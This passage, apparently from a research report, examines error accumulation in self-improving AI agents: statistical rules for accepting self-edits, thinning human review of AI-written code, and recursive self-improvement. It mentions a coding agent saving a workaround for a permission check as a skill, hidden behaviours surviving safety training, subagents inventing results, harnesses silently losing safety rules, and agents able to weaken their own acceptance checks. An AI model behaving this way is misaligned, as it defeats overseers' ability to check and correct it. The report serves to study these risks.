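For example, suppose the parent fails 40% of the time and the edit raises success on failed tasks by 12.5 points. L is then 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.05. If performance on solved tasks changes by 2 points on average, the loss is at most 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012. The agent therefore improves by at least 3.8 points.

### The two-part rule

Nobody knows the true values of L, D and Z, so Cai and colleagues work with estimates and a bound on the error of each. Their rule, which they call Two-Gate, requires an estimated gain on failed tasks of at least τ and an estimated change on solved tasks of at most δ. The thresholds must also leave a positive guaranteed gain after the rule assumes the worst about every error:

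Δ = τ − e(L) − (1 − Z + e(Z))·(δ + e(D)) > 0

Here e(L), e(D) and e(Z) are the error bounds, and Z is the estimated failure rate. In this example, Z = 0.4, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, with error bounds of 0.01 on the solved-task change and 0.02 on the failure rate. The table shows the decision on an edit whose estimates meet both thresholds, for two sizes of error in the gain.

| | Gain error 0.015 | Gain error 0.035 |
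|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain on failed tasks | 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035 | 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015 |
| Largest loss on solved tasks | 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.0186 | 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.0186 |
| Guaranteed gain, Δ | 0.0164 | −0.0036 |
| Decision | Keep | Refuse |

The refused edit may be just as good as the accepted one, but the evidence for it is weaker. The rule is stricter than the sealed audit in the Atari experiments, which accepted slightly lower scores to allow for noise.

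These error bounds only illustrate the arithmetic. In the formulas that Cai and colleagues derive, the other two bounds depend partly on the uncertainty about the failure rate. If e(Z) is 0.02, then e(L) is at least 0.02 and e(D) is at least 0.033, so neither edit would satisfy the rule.

Narrow bounds also require a lot of data. Under their formula, estimating the failure rate to within 2 points with 99% confidence requires about 6,600 independent tasks. With 60 tasks, the bound is 21 points at the same confidence level.

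Random variation also makes solved tasks look less stable than they are. If two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving a task and each attempts it three times, their measured success rates will differ by 31 percentage points on average. The rule will therefore reject many harmless edits unless both agents attempt each task many times.

### Adding up the guarantees

The guaranteed gains of successive accepted edits add up. Suppose an agent tries 20 edits, each decision has at most a 0.5% chance of relying on a bound that fails, and the rule accepts eight edits with a guaranteed gain of 1.64 points each. The chance that any of the 20 decisions relies on a failed bound is at most 10%. The agent has therefore improved by at least 8 × 1.64, or 13.1 points, with at least 90% probability.

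The calculation doesn't require the edits to be independent, which matters because each edit starts from the result of earlier ones. It counts rejected edits too, since each could have been wrongly accepted. Unlike PACE's guarantee, this one covers the whole run, but someone must divide up the allowed error beforehand. Doing so moderately increases the number of tasks needed. For the same precision, cutting the error probability from 10% to 0.5% takes about twice as many tasks.

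A small average loss can still include serious damage to a small group of tasks. With δ = 0.02, an edit could break every task in a group that makes up 2% of the solved tasks. Cai and colleagues also describe a stricter limit on the average change among the worst-affected tasks. Checking this limit for the worst 5% can take about 20 times as many tasks.

The guarantee also doesn't protect the agent's ability to edit its own code. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first edit leaves the agent unable to produce another worthwhile improvement. HyperAgents' task scores might not show this kind of damage.

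### The ceiling

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to repair, but the rule still allows for a loss of up to δ on the solved tasks. Eventually no possible gain is large enough to cover that loss. If J is the agent's average score and e is the combined measurement error, the rule can't accept another edit once J reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − e

If the score is the share of tasks solved, then 1 − Z equals J. With δ = 0.02, the ceiling is about 98% when measurements are perfect and 93% when e is 0.05.

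The rule causes this limit, and better versions of the agent may still exist. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for a particular edit instead of the largest loss allowed. Suppose the refused edit from the table had an estimated gain of exactly 0.05 and measured losses of 0.005. Its guaranteed gain would be 0.05 − 0.035 − 0.62 × 0.015, or 0.0057, so the second rule would keep the edit.

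Small remaining gains take many runs to confirm under any rule. When the gap to a perfect score shrinks to a tenth of its size, every reliable procedure needs at least ten times as many runs in the worst case. In Cai and colleagues' example, their second rule needs up to about a hundred times as many tasks and a hundred times as many runs per task. Procedures that need fewer runs may exist, since the paper leaves a wide gap between how many runs are necessary and how many are enough.

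### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a fixed reward, meaning that the scorer applies the same standard to every version. The guarantee weakens if that standard differs from what users want. If each outcome's score can be off by up to 0.01, the child's score could be too high and the parent's too low. The guaranteed gain in real value then falls by 0.02, which is more than the 0.0164 guaranteed in the example.

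The test tasks must also represent what users ask for. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 tasks came from only two software projects, so even a precise score on them would not support a guarantee for software repair in general. Users may also bring harder tasks to an agent that has improved. Cai and colleagues give corrections for such changes, but before deploying the agent, a developer would need a limit on how much the tasks could change.

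Finally, the test tasks must be hidden from the editor and refreshed after each accepted edit. The old results record the parent's failures, which may differ from the new agent's, and they are no longer independent evidence about the new agent because they helped select it. This guarantee would not have applied to most of the systems in earlier sections, which used one fixed benchmark throughout a run. Several of them also showed the editor failures from that benchmark.

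### When an agent can reuse its tests

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that an agent can safely reuse a validation set if there is a limit on what it can turn itself into. The paper describes an agent as a learner that chooses a prediction rule from a family of rules, and whose edits can change that family.

The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. With a polynomial of degree 39, it can match any labels, even random ones, on 40 different numbers, so a perfect fit to those numbers is no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit can reach this point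 through a series of edits that each look like progress.

According to the main theorem, the agent can learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever the task, if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through its edits has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Even if each version holds only one fixed set of answers, the versions the agent could switch to may together match any set of labels.

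Wang and colleagues also call their acceptance rule Two-Gate, but its second condition differs from Cai and colleagues'. The rule accepts a new version only if the error on validation tasks falls by a margin τ plus an allowance for noise, and the version belongs to a family of limited flexibility that was fixed before the validation results were seen. The allowance covers every member of that family at once, so the agent can test any number of edits on the same tasks.

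With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many edits the rule can accept. If the error starts at 40%, the best possible error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the rule can accept at most 15 edits.

Capping the harness's length would satisfy the theorem in principle, since only a finite number of texts would fit. But the cap gives little practical protection. For prompts of up to 1,000 one-byte characters, a standard bound requires about 1.1 million tasks to cover every possible prompt to within 5 points. The theorem shows when a guarantee is impossible, but it doesn't imply that a typical agent will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern models often perform far better than such worst-case bounds suggest.

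Their rule also works only if the agent can't weaken it. Developers could make the rule unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or require every edit to the rule to pass a similar check. Wang and colleagues leave open what would protect the check in the last option.

### Harmful edits and missed improvements

Cai and colleagues used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, to test a rule based on error bounds. The target was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50 points on solved ones. The rule accepted two of the 288 outputs produced by three editing procedures, although about a third of the outputs appeared to meet the target on separate tasks.

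At least one of the rejected edits seems to have been a real improvement. Its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. In later runs, its overall gain on the separate tasks was at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence.

The other rejections are harder to judge, because the estimates come from three runs per task and the limit on solved tasks was very loose. With λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.50, the condition λ > (1 − Z)δ holds only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks, so meeting the target didn't guarantee an overall gain for a better agent.

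*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in agents that revise their own skill documents for simulated financial trading. At each update, the agent proposed several new versions of a skill. An open rule accepted updates freely, while a rule with safeguards required evidence of improvement and checked for regressions. The researchers then tested all the candidates on unseen trading episodes.

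| | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted edits that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved harmful acceptances but did not make validation better at predicting results on unseen episodes. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer edits. In a related comparison, safeguards lowered the acceptance rate by 60.7 percentage points, so they removed at least 60.7% of acceptances. If the table reports harmful edits as a share of all decisions, those edits fell by only half. An edit that passed the safeguards could then have been at least as likely to do harm as one that passed the open rule, although it was also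 more likely to help.

When the agent proposed four versions instead of one, the best version improved, but the gap between it and the version the rule chose also grew. Better candidates help little if validation can't distinguish them from worse ones.

The safeguards still seem to have been worthwhile, because agents that used them performed better on unseen episodes, both similar and unfamiliar, and lost less of what they had learned earlier. These results come from one trading benchmark in which agents edited text, so the trade-off could differ for agents that edit code.

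Better evidence would reduce both kinds of mistake, but it is expensive to collect for coding agents. If edits change as many outcomes as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and testing one child agent on 550 would cost about $3,200 at the run's 2025 prices.

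When developers can't do that much testing, they have to decide whether it is worse to miss an improvement or to accept a harmful edit. A missed improvement usually wastes one attempt, and the agent can propose it again, whereas later versions inherit a harmful edit. This favours a strict rule for the version that people use. In a search for better agents, the same rule would discard versions such as the two lower-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. An archive can keep such versions without anyone deploying them.

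## Self-modification in working software and inside AI companies

The evidence on how errors build up is less complete for working software than for experiments. Experiments have fixed tasks, a harness that logs every edit, and a researcher who measures the result, while working software rarely has all three.

### Gas Town

Gas Town is a program by the developer Steve Yegge that coordinates many coding agents. He meant it to be reusable, but in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he says he only ever used it to build itself. By his account, it worked brilliantly with Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and broke down with Opus 4.7. He says the newer model had a "just two more things" tic. It always had another small adjustment to make to Gas Town, so the program was never ready for real work.

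If Yegge is right, the trouble was a failure to stop, not one bad edit. Similarly, GPT-4o was still revising its own prompt after 101 rounds in Stroganov's study. But Yegge's account is one developer's recollection, without logs or scores, and he adds that Gas Town had other problems. In *Welcome to Gas City*, Yegge (2026) also says that he had moved all his work to a successor program by May. His account therefore can't separate the effect of the new model from that of faults already in the code.

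### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

At AI companies, models write much of the code that people use to build later models, and those later models then edit the code too. This loop is longer than the Darwin Gödel Machine's because it includes training a new model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

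Anthropic's engineers direct Claude and review its work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third is an improvement. However, Anthropic attributes the buggy code to its engineers, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote.

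Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude judged which sessions succeeded. Many staff think Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as code written by people, though some disagree.

A human reviewer can be an external check on a coding agent if the agent can't merge its own changes. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. A company in this position can either merge code more slowly or have people review less of it.

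### Less human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

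| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The records can't show whether reviewers read those pull requests carefully before approving them.

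Studies of open-source projects also find gaps in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 332 active projects and found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap was not consistent when the researchers weighted results by contributor, so it could partly reflect who uses AI.

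When people do review AI-written code, they may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

### What a flat revert rate can reveal

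Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at this company as AI use grew. Developers tend to undo changes that visibly break a product, so the share would probably have risen if AI had suddenly begun to write much worse code. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and their data support that.

But the share can fall even when the number of faults rises. As developers used more AI, their pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 and their reverts by 1.4. A team that had made 100 pull requests, including five reverts, would now make 180, including seven reverts. The share would fall from 5% to 3.9%.

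Counting reverts also misses every fault that developers repair with a new change. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This comparison leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that surface later.

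Slow damage is the hardest kind to detect from reverts. Developers are unlikely to revert a change because it made a long function longer or deleted a security check that no attacker has tested yet. A faulty change is also hard to revert once later code depends on it, like the early mistake in SlopCodeBench that became harder to correct as the program grew. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the company's AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended.

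The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because late in the study the company began letting an automated system approve some pull requests. If this made the approval process more lenient, the merge rate could have held steady even as the code got worse.

One result suggests that older code limits how much AI can help developers. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. If age itself causes the difference, the gains could shrink as today's new code gets older. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which might explain the difference instead.

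### Research agents that did not change course

Reviewing an agent's work limits errors only if someone acts on the review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this over six days of work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for calls to the model. The papers' original authors graded the results as submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

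The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When a more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

Neither agent started over. One considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for. It had 110 hours left but never tried another approach. Both agents could have started over by handing the task to a subagent, a helper with a fresh context that didn't include the failed attempts.

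The agents were much better at correcting small errors. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. One agent also checked a surprising result and found that a statistical mistake had caused it. So the agents could repair a step in a plan but didn't question the plan. A self-modifying agent with the same habit could keep refining a badly designed harness, much as SICA's early ideas shaped its later edits.

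There are other explanations. Kirgis and colleagues required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to abandon the project. The AI reviewer also rejected every draft, so the agents could not learn from it which drafts were better. The agents decided how to respond to each rejection, whereas an acceptance rule with rollback would have discarded the rejected draft.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' harness after a set of trial runs. The model gave too much weight to a single run and made broad changes, none of which seemed to address the main problems. Similarly, editors in the controlled experiments often rewrote far more than they needed to fix the failure.

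The study covers only two research questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness reproduced most of the failures. That agent managed its budget differently, spending nearly all of it in just over two days.

### Errors as a brake on runaway improvement

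Some researchers worry that AI systems will improve their successors faster and faster until people can no longer control them. Error accumulation could make this less likely, because time lost to faulty code and mistaken research slows progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Their basic model has two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and C is the capability of the resulting models. Better models help researchers find further improvements in A. If Ȧ is the pace of those improvements, progress accelerates when

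ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Y, X) is an elasticity, the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. The product is the feedback through better models.

Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 1% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.9, so growth slows over time. If the research effect rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

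Cunningham and colleagues estimate from real data that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, but they see signs that it is rising. The 9% figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Anthropic notes that developers can overestimate this.

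The model does not include errors. Adding errors that always waste a fifth of the work would slow research at every level of capability, but a 1% rise in capability would still speed it up by the same percentage as it would without errors. A constant rate of waste therefore delays acceleration but does not prevent it. Errors would weaken the feedback only if the wasted share grew as models improved.

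If a better model doubles the amount of research work and the wasted share stays at 20%, useful work also doubles. If the wasted share rises to 40%, useful work grows by a factor of only 1.5, and if it falls to 10%, by a factor of 2.25. The wasted share could rise because there are too few human reviewers. Anthropic reports that staff correct Claude less often each month, which suggests that the share could fall, though people who are short of time may also correct less.

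The best argument that errors slow progress is that progress is limited by its slowest part. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Cutting that step's computing power to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, and no further improvement to that step can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also improves the other step. Careful checking and the decision to abandon a failing project could limit progress in the same way.

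However, errors may cause the least delay in the work that matters most for self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small model, and the code had to keep passing fixed correctness checks. A faulty edit fails such checks and wastes little work. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Progress could therefore accelerate in a narrow set of skills that improve AI, even if agents remain poor at open-ended work.

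### Safety losses that capability scores miss

The same easily run tests could make error accumulation more dangerous, because safety errors could build up while developers correct capability errors. Developers measure capability constantly, so they tend to notice and remove edits that reduce it. But an edit that weakens a safety property without lowering any score can persist in later versions, as happened in the experiments on overlapping safety rules.

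Gong and colleagues describe how this could carry over from an agent to a new model. Suppose a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a skill and earns high scores by using it. A company might then train a new model on records of that work, and the new model could learn the workaround even if someone has deleted the skill.

Unwanted traits can also be hard to find in training data. Gong and colleagues cite research in which a model passed on a trait through data it had generated, even though the trait was not visible in the data's content. They also cite experiments in which hidden behaviours survived later safety training. This matters because more safety training is the obvious way to restore what earlier changes removed.

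Most of this evidence concerns a single change or a single model, and Gong and colleagues say that such studies do not by themselves show that safety declines over successive updates. They consider it an open question whether protections survive long sequences of mixed updates. Anthropic considers it possible that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, will compound as models build their successors, and equally possible that well-aligned models will find safety methods that people have missed.

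The strongest objection is that developers can also measure safety. Gong and colleagues recommend that developers include security checks when choosing which updates to keep, so that they select safe solutions over unsafe shortcuts. This protects the properties the checks cover. Whether it is enough depends on how many important properties developers fail to test, which is hard to estimate from the tests they run.

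Both effects could occur together, and slower capability gains would not by themselves protect safety. In So and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, harnesses lost safety rules without getting any better at their tasks. Slower progress would help people find such losses only if they used the extra time to look for them.

The published figures can't show which effect is stronger. To measure how much errors slow research, AI companies would have to report what share of research effort goes into finding and repairing errors in AI-written work, and whether it rises with each new model. To measure the loss of safety, they would have to run the same safety tests on successive models and trace which code, skills and training data each one inherited. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could publish without revealing secrets, including the share of technical advances that AI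 produces. They found no public data on one basic input, the computing power that companies use to run AI models for research.
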